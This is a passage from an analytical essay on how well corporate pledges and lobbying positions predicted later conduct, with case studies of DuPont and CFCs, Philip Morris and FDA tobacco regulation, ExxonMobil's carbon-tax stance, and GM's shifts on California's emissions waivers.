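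The spokeswoman's remark contradicts Smith's claim that DuPont was already lobbying for deeper cuts between 1986 and 1988. Smith supports the claim by quoting testimony from July 1990 that describes a change of position roughly a year earlier, so the testimony probably refers to what DuPont said after March 1988.

On 22 February 1988, Senators Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger wrote to DuPont and asked it to honor its pledge. Richard Heckert, by then DuPont's chairman, replied on 4 March. He repeated the pledge but said that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*).

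Eleven days later, the Ozone Trends Panel announced its results. More than 100 scientists had reanalyzed the satellite and ground measurements and found that average ozone over the Northern Hemisphere was 1.7% to 3% lower in 1986 than in 1969, with winter losses of up to 6.2% (Climate Institute (1988)). On 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's refusal, DuPont said its goal was to phase out CFCs completely.

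The announcement gave no end date. DuPont later committed to stopping by the turn of the century, and it was still making some CFCs in 1995, at the US government's request, it said. Company officials denied that the senators' letter had affected the decision. But when they visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Stafford, who had instigated the letter (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*).

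### Science or profit?

DuPont said it had simply followed the science. One of its managers testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe find this explanation incomplete. They argue that DuPont had commercial reasons to want international regulation by 1986, and that the 1988 announcement only sped up a transition the company had already begun.

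CFCs had become a poor business. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many plants, and Smith puts DuPont's after-tax operating income from CFCs at 3% of sales in the early 1980s. CFCs brought in about 2% of the company's revenue. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition because they were harder to make. At five times the price, it could lose 80% of its sales volume without losing revenue, although its costs would also be higher.

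Customers would not pay that much while they could still buy cheap CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Smaller producers without large laboratories had the most to lose, which makes this partly a case of raising rivals' costs.

Ted Parson, a law professor who wrote the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), disputes a popular version of this story in which DuPont already had substitutes and used the treaty to sell them. In a reply published in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says DuPont and the other producers stopped their research soon after the threat of regulation receded in 1979 and 1980. DuPont had nothing new to report when the EPA asked it about alternatives in 1986. Parson dates the key breakthroughs to early 1988 and the years after, and says the threat of regulation drove the research.

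DuPont's estimates support Parson on this point. The first row gives Parson's paraphrase of a DuPont report, and the others come from the company's public statements.

| When DuPont spoke | Time needed for substitutes | Expected cost compared with CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Ten years of research | At least twice as much |
| September 1986 | About five years, with the right incentives | Not given |
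| September 1987 | Five to seven years | Two to five times as much |
| March 1988 | About five years, for refrigeration | Not given |

DuPont introduced its first Suva refrigerants, the main replacements for Freon, in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*. That was five years after the 1986 estimate, so the estimate was about right. DuPont could have given a pessimistic estimate to avoid regulation, but the release date suggests that it didn't exaggerate much, at least by 1986.

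The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thinks Parson overstates the case. In a response quoted in *lost in ozone again* (2011), Pielke notes that DuPont identified HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute, in 1976 and in 1980 patented a way to make it. DuPont also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. An anonymous former lobbyist for the car-parts industry recalled that in 1987 the industry knew substitutes existed and expected them to be more expensive and slightly worse. But a patent on a process does not show that a factory can use it to make the chemical at a price customers will pay.

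Some people have also suggested that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were expiring. Smith says the CFC patents expired in the 1940s, so their expiry can't explain a decision made in the 1980s. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had played no part.

Sources conflict on how much DuPont spent on research into substitutes. Smith says it spent $3 million to $4 million a year in the late 1970s, while Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives about $70 million for the second half of the decade. In September 1987 DuPont's spokeswoman put the total so far at $15 million, which is much closer to Smith's figure. The sources agree more on the timing. Spending stopped in the early 1980s, resumed around 1986 and, according to Falkner, passed $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. The largest spending came after the treaty, as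 one would expect from Parson's account.

Parson's objection weakens the popular version more than it weakens Maxwell and Briscoe's argument. Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. The description fits an article that Maxwell wrote with Sanford Weiner. But by 1997, Maxwell and Briscoe described the breakthrough only as something European producers suspected, and they called DuPont's progress on substitutes "limited". Their argument requires only that DuPont expected to be better than its rivals at developing substitutes.

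The profit explanation fits DuPont's behavior between the treaty and the announcement less well. If DuPont wanted a ban, it is odd that the company called the Montreal cuts unnecessary and turned the senators down. Maxwell and Briscoe answer that DuPont wanted a slow transition, over 20 or 30 years. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since both support and resistance would then fit it.

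Profit also can't easily explain the date. DuPont's margins and laboratories were much the same on 24 March as on 4 March, and the main change was in the evidence. But the panel's report also made stricter regulation more likely, and DuPont officials knew it. One vice president warned colleagues that another producer might announce a phase-out first and take the credit. The most likely explanation is that DuPont could keep its pledge at little cost because its CFC business was weak, and that the panel's report determined when it did so. This record doesn't show how much of the report's effect came from concern about ozone and how much from fear of regulation.

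### What an observer could have forecast

An observer in 1980 should have expected DuPont to fight any further regulation of CFCs and to keep producing them for years. The Alliance was better evidence than the pledge, because it showed how DuPont was responding to a pending proposal. The research budget would have been better evidence still, because DuPont stopped working on substitutes, which it would have had a strong reason to continue if it thought it might soon have to keep its promise.

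By the end of September 1986, the best forecast was that DuPont would support a limit on growth and oppose deep cuts. DuPont had said almost exactly that in its statement, and the forecast would have been right for the next 18 months. Greenpeace quotes the company saying in 1979 that nobody had ever detected ozone depletion, and in its 1986 statement DuPont again cited the lack of any measured global decline. DuPont had not stopped production in response to model predictions or the Antarctic hole. An observer could therefore have seen that a measured loss over much of the world would remove its main argument.

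In February 1988 it was reasonable to expect DuPont to refuse the senators. Someone who took the pledge literally might have wrongly expected the company to stop in late 1987, when the Antarctic flights tied chlorine to the hole. It would also have been wrong to infer from CFC sales alone that DuPont would hold out until governments forced it to stop. The most useful fact was that a large scientific panel, whose only member from industry was DuPont's McFarland, was about to report on global ozone. An observer who knew this should have considered a reversal within months a serious possibility, though few people would have expected it to take only 20 days.

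The pledge was therefore a poor guide to DuPont's lobbying, though it gave a better indication of what might eventually change the company's mind. It was almost no evidence of whether CFCs were dangerous, since DuPont made it while publicly dismissing the theory that they damaged the ozone layer.

### Who decides that the condition has been met

In his letter of 4 March 1988, Heckert could repeat the pledge and refuse to act on it because DuPont had kept the right to judge the evidence. DuPont was not alone in its view, though the refusal looks evasive in hindsight. In December 1987 Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said new research had convinced him that a 50% cut would be enough to maintain ozone levels (Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*). He had earlier wanted a 95% cut. When a regulator can read the evidence that way, a company can say in good faith that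 the pledge's condition has not been met, and outsiders can't tell whether it is sincere or stalling.

Smith proposes that a company in DuPont's position should publish objective standards of proof in advance and stop production if the evidence meets them. DuPont could, for example, have promised to stop within five years if a named scientific body found that global ozone had fallen by 1%. The senators could then have asked whether the body had found such a fall, and DuPont's opinion of the evidence would have mattered much less. AI companies' conditional pledges to slow or stop work have the same weakness when the company itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable.

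Standards set in advance can also miss unexpected dangers. In 1975 nobody expected an ozone hole over Antarctica, and a threshold for average global ozone loss might have let DuPont ignore it. A pledge could cover surprises by letting an outside panel judge new evidence as it arrives, but the company would give up far more control, and DuPont never offered such a pledge.

Even so, the vague promise later embarrassed DuPont, which was proud of its environmental reputation. Three senators quoted the promise in a letter to the company 13 years after DuPont made it.

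## Philip Morris and federal regulation of tobacco

Philip Morris USA makes Marlboro, and in 2009 it sold about half the cigarettes in the United States. In August 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, claimed authority over cigarettes too. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Philip Morris spent the next nine years asking Congress to grant that power, while its main rivals objected. Congress granted it in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which President Obama signed in June 2009.

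A 1998 settlement with 46 states put Philip Morris's internal documents in a public library, so outsiders rely less on what its officials chose to tell them than they do for DuPont's reasoning on CFCs. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched that library for documents dated between October 1998 and December 2004. They started with the terms "FDA", "regulatory strategy" and "societal alignment", then added names and phrases they came across as they searched. They found more than 18,000 documents, of which about 3,000 were relevant. Most dated from 2000 and 2001. The library had only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004, so the study covers the origins of the policy much better than the later bargaining over the law.

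### Supporting regulation after winning in court

The industry had already shown some willingness to accept FDA regulation. In 1997 the big tobacco companies agreed with state attorneys general on a deal that included limited FDA authority, but Congress did not approve it. The 1998 settlement that replaced it gave the states less money and included no role for the FDA, as Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* recounts.

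Philip Morris began discussing a new policy internally in October 1998, while its lawyers were still fighting the FDA. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* quotes a 1999 company presentation that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on open questions about less harmful products. According to Barker (2009), in *Thank You for Regulating*, the change became public in February 2000, a few weeks before the Supreme Court ruled. The lawsuit was therefore not reliable evidence of the company's settled view of regulation.

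Philip Morris asked for regulation just after defeating it. The company explained, both publicly and privately, that it thought some regulation was inevitable, and it expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to write a milder law than a later Democratic one would. This was strategic accommodation, and it came years before any bill had the votes to pass, so early support for regulation does not rule out that motive.

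### Public and private reasons

In June 2000 Philip Morris said that the industry would benefit from knowing what the rules were. It also told state legislators in an open letter that its reason for supporting regulation was "simple": regulation could bring stability, consistency and predictability.

Before explaining its position in more detail publicly, the company paid for 12 focus groups to find out which explanations people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, and a national poll in March 2001 had similar results. The company then settled on "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages, according to an internal memo, along with making sure that only informed adults choose to smoke. Predictability may well have been a real motive, since the company had mentioned it early on. But people often trust a company more when it admits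 to a selfish reason, and Philip Morris had already tested how people responded to such an admission.

Inside the company, executives talked more about its reputation. Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board in March 2001 that regulation was part of "Societal Alignment," the company's plan to make the public see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate corporation. The company's polling found that 50% of adults had an unfavorable view of Philip Morris, and that this fell to 35% when they learned it supported FDA regulation. The bad image was hurting the share price, the company's political influence and its employees' morale.

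Philip Morris was also concerned about lawsuits. When the US Department of Justice accused the industry of racketeering, the company cited its support for FDA regulation as proof that it had changed. McDaniel and Malone expected a better image to help the company with jurors as well.

They concluded that image was the main motive. Their evidence is good, though the search may have slightly exaggerated the role of image, since searching for "societal alignment", the name of the image program, would naturally turn up documents about image. The company was also fairly open about this motive. Mark Berlind, a lawyer for Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, said in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* that supporting the legislation would strengthen Philip Morris's reputation as the "most responsible" cigarette maker. The public and private explanations differed mainly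 in emphasis.

### What the company asked for

The differences were larger on particular bills. In March 2001 Philip Morris published a white paper on the regulation it wanted. By then its law firm had drafted several model bills, and the company had given members of Congress legislative language.

The white paper left out one of Philip Morris's main conditions for supporting federal regulation. The company wanted to keep the protection of a 1965 law on cigarette labels, which preempts certain lawsuits against tobacco companies under state law. When staff working for Senator Bill Frist drafted a bill in 2000 that would have removed this protection, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told them that Philip Morris "would do everything in our power to kill this bill". Readers could have learned a good deal from the white paper about what the company wanted, but not that it would oppose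 any law that removed this protection.

In 2001 Philip Morris favored two bills, a later one from Frist and a narrower one from Representative Tom Davis, but it didn't want to appear to be dictating terms. Parrish told the Washington Post in June that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill and did not back it. Meanwhile, the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, a letter seeking cosponsors and an op-ed for Davis to use. After Berlind admitted to a trade publication that Philip Morris preferred the two bills, an executive at the firm wrote to him, "I would still not concede the obvious". Philip Morris understated its support because open support might have hurt the bill's chances, whereas observers usually worry that a company will exaggerate its support.

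Philip Morris also benefited from its rivals' opposition to federal regulation. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that it was "actually a good thing" for the other companies to be opposed, since nobody could then call the effort pro-tobacco. A split in an industry can therefore make a company that supports regulation look more public-spirited than it is.

The company also had polls to show politicians. Its pollsters first asked voters to choose between no further regulation and regulating tobacco almost out of existence, and then offered a compromise that resembled the company's position. When asked in that order, 70% supported the compromise.

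The major health groups opposed the Davis bill. They objected to a clause that protected the taste of cigarettes, because companies could have used it to block almost any change that reduced smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids criticized Philip Morris's own proposal for similar reasons, saying it would make existing cigarettes the "gold standard" for all future ones. In 2004 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine sponsored a different bill, which both the company and the health groups backed. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2007) says the bill resulted from months of negotiation over the two sides' interests. The law that passed in 2009 descended from this bill. The table compares it with what McDaniel and Malone found the company seeking in 2001.

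| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Rules for cigarettes, not medical devices | A separate set of rules for tobacco |
| Nicotine | No power to eliminate it | The FDA can reduce it but not to zero |
| Ingredients and design | No changes that make cigarettes unappealing | The FDA can order changes that protect public health |
| Warnings on packs | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Text and pictures on half of the front and back |
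| "Light" and "ultra light" | Companies keep using the terms | Banned unless the FDA approves |
| Reduced-risk products | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population |

Philip Morris got what it wanted on the legal category and on nicotine but made concessions on everything else in the table, although lawsuits delayed the picture warnings for more than a decade. The law also exempted menthol from its ban on flavored cigarettes and stopped the FDA from raising the minimum purchase age above 18, two terms that Barker criticized in an earlier version. The industry critic PRWatch claimed in *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* that the proposal gave the company "many, and probably most" of the measures it preferred. The table makes "most" hard to accept, though "many" seems fair.

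McDaniel and Malone thought that Philip Morris probably knew in 2004 that the FDA provisions would not survive the final negotiations between the House and Senate. If so, its endorsement carried little risk. But the company kept supporting the legislation in 2007, after Democrats had taken control of Congress and the bill had a real chance of passing, and still supported it when it became law. A company that was only pretending to support the bill would have had good reason to start objecting once it could pass.

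### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Smaller cigarette makers said Philip Morris supported the bill because restrictions on advertising would freeze market shares and leave it permanently on top. Some critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". In 2007 a Morningstar analyst said in NBC News' *Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume* that Reynolds American, the maker of Camel, did not want to be stuck with 10% of the market. Other analysts said Philip Morris could absorb the costs of regulation more easily than its competitors and was ahead of them in developing less harmful products.

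Reynolds was not a neutral critic. It said it could accept FDA regulation as long as the agency couldn't make cigarettes so unappealing that smokers would stop wanting them. Philip Morris had asked for nearly the same protection in 2001. Still, the argument about advertising doesn't depend on Reynolds's motives. A new or growing brand needs to reach smokers who buy other brands, while the leading brand mostly needs to keep the customers it has. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which wanted the law, conceded to Investor's Business Daily that the law could strengthen Philip Morris's position.

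McDaniel and Malone report no document in which executives said they wanted to freeze the market. This absence is weak evidence against the theory, since a company with half the market has legal reasons not to put that goal in writing.

Marlboro's share has changed little since the law passed. Altria (2010) put it at 41.9% of retail sales in 2008 and 41.8% in 2009. It reached a record in 2010, which Altria (2011) credited to new products. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026) reported that it was down to 39.5% by the third quarter of 2026. Such a small change, a little over two percentage points in 17 years, looks like what Reynolds had feared.

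But the same figures would also fit a market where the leader had a strong brand. The 1998 settlement had already restricted advertising, so any freeze may have started before 2009. Competition also continued after the law passed. Altria blamed Marlboro's small loss of share in 2009 mainly on heavier promotional spending by competitors, and Philip Morris's total share fell that year from 50.9% to 49.9%. Marlboro's share alone isn't enough to test the charge. That would require knowing whether shares across the whole market moved less after the law than before it, and whether the advertising rules caused the difference.

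### How the company behaved under the law

In August 2009 Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies, which had opposed the law, sued to overturn its main restrictions on marketing. Philip Morris, which had asked for the law, did not join them. By the most direct test, its support was a good predictor of whether it would accept the law.

Philip Morris's support for federal regulation was a worse guide to how it would treat the regulator. In March 2015 the FDA issued guidance under which some changes to a product's label or package quantity created a new product that needed the agency's review. Philip Morris, Reynolds and others sued, arguing that Congress had let the FDA approve labels in advance only in narrow circumstances. In August 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2016) agreed with the companies about labels but sided with the FDA on quantities. *Tobacco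 companies get partial win in FDA labeling fight* (Dye, 2016) reported that an Altria spokesman called labels the main focus of the lawsuit.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2016) thought the decision was a serious mistake. They pointed out that under the court's reasoning, the FDA could authorize Marlboros in teddy bear packages as long as the cigarettes inside were the same. They also noted that the FDA had offered companies a shortened review, so the burden was lighter than the companies had suggested in their lawsuit.

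The lawsuit does not show that Philip Morris had been insincere, because a company can support a regulator's authority and still dispute its limits. The court found that the FDA had exceeded those limits on labels. But Philip Morris and Reynolds were on the same side of the lawsuit, which would have surprised anyone who took "we support FDA regulation" to mean that Philip Morris would be more cooperative. The white paper was a better guide to the company's conduct than the slogan, because Philip Morris had used it to ask for limits on the agency from the start.

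The company's products were also consistent with what it had said. Parrish said in 2007 that the bill could make companies compete on reducing the harm from tobacco, but Philip Morris insisted throughout that adults had a right to smoke, and it never offered to stop selling cigarettes. The year after the law passed, it was promoting Marlboro Special Blend and Marlboro Skyline Menthol. Altria bought a large maker of smokeless tobacco in January 2009, and it now sells nicotine pouches. In October 2026 it was introducing two new pouch flavors, Blueberry Mint and Mango Pineapple, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria defends premium and discount cigarettes while going nationwide on smoke-free pouches* (2026). But it was also promoting a Marlboro line called Cowboy Cut and gaining share at the cheap end of the market with its Basic cigarettes.

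None of this was evidence about whether smoking is dangerous, which scientists had settled long before Philip Morris changed its position on FDA regulation.

### Bad motives and bad rules

The law could have been good for the public even if Philip Morris wanted it for its own benefit. A rule could keep many teenagers from starting to smoke and also keep Reynolds's Camel from catching up with Philip Morris's Marlboro. Reynolds would have a reasonable complaint, but the teenagers would still be better off. Similarly, Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists supported the same law for different reasons.

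The company's motives matter more when the benefit it wants would harm the public. Philip Morris's polling found that 63% of Americans agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. If a better image helped the company by reassuring smokers so that they put off quitting, those smokers would be harmed. Frozen market shares, by contrast, mostly affect how money is divided among cigarette companies. Knowing the motive helps in deciding which effects of the law to check.

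Health experts disagreed about those effects. Barker cites Michael Siegel, a professor of public health, who told a Senate committee that the law would save no lives. Andrew von Eschenbach, who ran the FDA, warned that the bill might encourage smoking by making cigarettes seem safe, and that his agency lacked the necessary expertise. But David Kessler, who had led the FDA when it first tried to regulate cigarettes, called it "a strong bill". The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association had backed the 2004 version. Joe Nocera, a New York Times columnist, dismissed the critics as a "small minority", and Reason's *Philip Morris, Hero of the Anti-Smoking Movement* objected, with some justification, that he had not answered their arguments.

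Sales figures do not settle the disagreement either, because smoking had been declining for decades before 2009 and it is hard to say how much of the later decline to credit to the FDA. US cigarette sales fell by an estimated 8% in 2009, but the federal cigarette tax had risen sharply on 1 April, nearly three months before Obama signed the new law. Altria named the tax as a cause of its own falling sales. Its cigarette shipments were still falling in the third quarter of 2026, by an estimated 4%.

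Companies could easily work around some of the law's restrictions. They had to stop calling cigarettes "light," so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. Smokers who had believed that light cigarettes were safer could keep buying them by color.

Barker advised Congress to wait until it could pass a law without heavy industry influence and to reduce smoking by more direct means in the meantime. But waiting would have prolonged the situation described in the National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007), in which regulation was almost entirely up to the states, except for health warnings, where federal law preempted them. The Senate had already failed to pass a stricter bill in 1998, over a decade before the law that Philip Morris supported gave a federal agency power over what goes into a cigarette.

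## Oil and car companies on climate rules

DuPont and Philip Morris left unusually full records, but two companies are a small sample. Thousands of companies have lobbied the US government, many of them on climate policy, and researchers have tried to work out which side each was on. ExxonMobil and General Motors (GM) each supported a climate rule in public and later backed away from it, and looking closely at these two cases first makes the researchers' results easier to interpret.

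### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

ExxonMobil spent much of the 1990s and early 2000s disputing climate science and fighting limits on emissions. Shortly before Barack Obama became president in January 2009, its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax, which charges businesses for each tonne of carbon they emit. Obama wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Tillerson presented the tax as an alternative to that system, according to *Inside Exxon's playbook*, an investigation by Greenpeace's Unearthed unit.

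The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009. In 2013, after the bill had failed to become law, Tillerson said he "would not support putting a carbon tax in place today" because technology and less intrusive policies could still achieve a lot.

A company that wants neither a carbon tax nor cap-and-trade can still benefit from endorsing the tax. To use invented numbers, suppose cap-and-trade would cost the company $10 billion and has a 40% chance of passing, while a carbon tax would cost it $6 billion and has a 1% chance. Its expected cost is $4.06 billion. If its endorsement splits the supporters of climate action, the chance of cap-and-trade might fall to 35% and the chance of a tax rise to 2%, which would lower the expected cost to $3.62 billion. Tillerson's retreat matters because a company that liked the tax on its merits had little reason to drop it when the cap-and-trade bill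 failed, while a company using the tax to block that bill no longer needed it.

ExxonMobil later supported the tax again. In May 2021, reporters from Unearthed posed as recruiters and interviewed Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. McCoy said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, but that supporting one "gives us a talking point". He called the position "an effective advocacy tool" and agreed that the tax was never going to happen.

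ExxonMobil apologized after the recording came out (Michigan Public, 2021), and its chief executive was angry about it (Volcovici, 2021, *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy*). A company spokesman said McCoy had no part in developing its policy positions and that the company had clearly supported an economy-wide price on carbon. He said a tax lacked broad support, but the company was openly discussing other options, such as lower-carbon fuels.

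The spokesman's first point has some merit. A lobbyist knows how a company uses a position in Congress, but may not know why its leaders adopted it. And McCoy thought he was talking to recruiters, who might mistake cynicism for skill. Besides the famous quotation, he also said that ExxonMobil would support a carbon tax bill if lawmakers proposed one, according to Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). ExxonMobil's leaders could have sincerely preferred a tax to other climate rules while knowing they would probably never have to pay it.

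The recording is therefore good evidence of how ExxonMobil used the position, but weaker evidence of what its leaders wanted. Tillerson's retreat, which was public eight years earlier, is at least as informative about what they wanted. McCoy didn't mention it when he told the reporters that the company had been supporting the tax for a decade.

ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax did not mean it would accept other climate measures in 2021. McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist, said he talked every week to the office of Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator whose vote President Biden needed. He was trying to shrink Biden's $2 trillion infrastructure plan to about $800 billion for roads and bridges, which would remove its climate measures and reduce the need for higher corporate taxes. One of the tax changes would have cost ExxonMobil nearly $1 billion. The company replied that its lobbying was about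 the tax burden, which it had publicly opposed. If so, its public position on corporate taxes was a much better guide to its lobbying than its position on carbon.

ExxonMobil's later record is similar. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024) describes the company warning shareholders in May 2023 that a path to net-zero emissions would lower the global standard of living. Two months later, its comments to the EPA appeared not to support proposed limits on tailpipe emissions. Both statements are consistent with supporting a carbon tax, since a company could want the tax instead of other rules. But Congress never passed a carbon tax, so ExxonMobil could keep endorsing one while opposing the rules it faced.

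ExxonMobil's endorsement also risked very little, since the tax was not close to a vote. Leippold and colleagues cite an estimate by Meng and Rode that lobbying lowered the 2009 cap-and-trade bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, and one company's endorsement of a tax must have had far less effect. ExxonMobil could have given stronger evidence of sincerity by naming a tax rate and a bill and having McCoy press Manchin's office to support it, though even a sincere company might not use its influence on a bill that had no chance of passing.

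### Car makers and California

The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal government's if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states can adopt California's standards. In September 2019 President Trump said his administration would take that power away. It also planned to freeze federal fuel-economy standards at their 2021 level of about 30 miles per gallon in real driving, instead of letting them rise to 36 by 2025.

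Car makers split over Trump's proposed standards. Ford, BMW, Honda and Volkswagen had already agreed with California to meet stricter ones. In October, GM, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota and ten smaller car makers joined a lawsuit on the administration's side. According to an industry consultant cited in *Automakers side with Trump in legal fight with California* (Krisher and Knickmeyer, 2019), GM, Fiat Chrysler and Toyota made more money from large, less efficient vehicles than most of their competitors did. But GM's group did not endorse Trump's freeze. Its spokesman, John Bozzella, wanted a national standard that rose every year, so the two sides disagreed more about who should set the rule than about whether it should get stricter.

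GM changed sides on 23 November 2020, less than three weeks after Biden won the election. Its chief executive, Barra (2020), wrote to the heads of 11 environmental groups that GM was leaving the lawsuit immediately. She quoted Biden on electric cars and said that his goals and California's were aligned with GM's.

| When | President or president-elect | What GM did | Business circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
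| October 2019 | Trump | Joined the lawsuit against California's authority | Large vehicles were especially profitable |
| November 2020 | Biden | Left the lawsuit | Planned spending on electric and self-driving cars had passed spending on gas and diesel |
| January 2022 | Biden | Recognized California's authority | This made GM eligible to sell cars to the state government |
| May 2025 | Trump | Lobbied the Senate to end California's waiver | Electric car sales had leveled off |

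The case is hard to interpret because, as the last two columns show, GM's position matched the president's every time, but GM also always had a business reason for it. In November 2020 it had just raised its planned spending on electric and self-driving cars to $27 billion, and a company investing that much in electric cars might well want rules that favor them. Still, GM had been announcing electric car investments all year without leaving the lawsuit, so the election explains the date better than the investments do. GM also gave up little by leaving, since a Biden administration was unlikely to keep defending Trump's policy.

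California's purchases of GM vehicles can explain only part of the company's 2022 decision to endorse the state's emissions standards. The state reportedly bought $58.6 million worth of them between 2016 and 2018 (American Machinist, *GM Endorses California Vehicle-Emissions Standards*, 2022). That is a small sum for one of the world's largest car makers, although the governor's goodwill may have been worth more.

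GM's letter to California committed the company to less than it seemed to. *GM recognizes California's authority to set vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2022) quotes GM as "committed to complying with California's regulations". A company can keep that promise and still ask Congress to abolish the regulations. In early 2025 GM issued a statement supporting the Transportation Freedom Act, a Republican bill to roll back emissions rules, saying that it had "long supported consistency in emissions regulations" and that parts of the bill would help (Capitol Releases). In May it emailed thousands of its office staff to ask them to urge their senators to end California's waiver. The Senate voted to do so that month, and Trump signed the repeal on 12 June. California immediately announced that it would sue (Price, 2025).

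The repealed rule was stricter than the ones at issue in 2019. It would have banned sales of new gas-powered cars by 2035, so a company could have accepted California's earlier standards in good faith and still opposed this one. Bozzella had promised in 2022 to work "cooperatively and constructively" with California. He called the new sales targets "never achievable" in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automaker Statement on Senate Repeal of California Gas Vehicle Ban* (2025). GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the company had been weeks away from being unable to sell customers the cars they wanted.

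GM had a goal of selling only electric cars by 2035, and Fast Company (2025) reported that the company still claimed to be aiming for it. A ban that applied to every car maker should have cost GM less if it expected to meet that goal anyway. Its lobbying against the ban was therefore some evidence that it doubted it would meet the goal, though it may also have wanted to get there on its own schedule, without penalties.

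Trellis' *Why General Motors lobbied against its own EV goals* (2026) traces GM's waning support to 2024, when electric car sales leveled off and Biden was still president. The 2025 reversal therefore looks less purely political than the one in 2020. Falling enthusiasm for electric cars gave GM a reason to oppose the rules, and Trump's return made it possible to get rid of them.

Ford is a useful comparison because it dealt with the same presidents. In March 2022, after the Biden administration restored California's authority over greenhouse gas standards, a Ford vice president said in the EPA's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2022) that complying with California's standards had been right "before the last election" and still was. In August 2025, the Trump administration proposed withdrawing the scientific finding that allowed the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases at all. Ford called the existing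 limits out of step with the market but warned that abolishing standards would undermine the stability it needed to invest. Honda made similar comments, while GM said nothing. All three companies had reasons to want weaker limits under Trump, but Ford and Honda asked for less than the administration was offering, which makes their position more informative.

GM's preference for a single national standard hardly changed. Its group asked for one in 2019, Barra hoped for one in the letter of November 2020, and GM's sustainability chief told Trellis in 2026 that "having one standard is always better". But how strict a standard GM seemed ready to accept did change. An observer could have predicted that GM would dislike separate state rules, but would have needed to know who was in power to predict much else. The same problem arises when an AI company asks for one federal rule without saying how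 strict it should be.

In June 2026 the EPA also sent Congress California's older waivers for possible repeal (Shepardson, in *US EPA sends California emissions rules to Congress for potential reversal*). These waivers cover earlier emission standards that don't ban gas-powered cars. A company that objected only to the 2035 ban would have much less reason to support this repeal, so what car makers say about it should be better evidence of their views than what they said in 2025.

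### Companies with exposed competitors

The split among car makers fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, which Kennard (2020) tests on climate policy in *The Enemy of My Enemy*. In Kennard's model, two companies sell the same product under a rule that raises the cost of each unit. A company gains from the rule only if its cost rises by less than half as much as its competitor's.

In an example that puts invented numbers into Kennard's formulas, two companies each sell 4 million units and earn $16 million. A rule that adds $1 to the first company's unit cost and $3 to the second's raises the first company's profit to about $18.8 million, because the second company produces less and the price goes up. If the rule adds only $1.50 to the second company's unit cost, the first company's profit falls to about $14.7 million, because its cost advantage is too small to make up for its own $1 increase.

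Companies sometimes realize only later that a rule gives them an advantage over competitors. In 2004 Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a ballot measure requiring more renewable power. Voters passed it, and Xcel found that the requirement burdened competitors with old gas plants far more than it burdened Xcel. By 2007 Xcel was campaigning for a stricter version. Its opposition in 2004 was sincere enough, but it had misjudged its own interests, which shows that a company's complaint that a rule will ruin it can be an honest mistake as well as a lie.

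Kennard tested the theory on the 2009 cap-and-trade bill, starting with 8,216 publicly traded companies in 276 industries. Missing data reduced the sample to about 2,700 companies in one analysis and 531 in another. Kennard counted a company as supporting the bill if it had both disclosed lobbying on it and publicly endorsed it. To estimate how much the bill would cost a company's competitors, Kennard calculated the share of them in areas with coal reserves, or in areas with a lot of coal-fired electricity generation.

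Companies with more exposed competitors were more likely to support the bill. A one-standard-deviation increase in that exposure raised the probability of support by around 70% of its usual level, which was low because most companies in the sample did not lobby for the bill at all. Companies that were themselves in coal-dependent areas were not significantly more or less likely to support it, which surprised Kennard.

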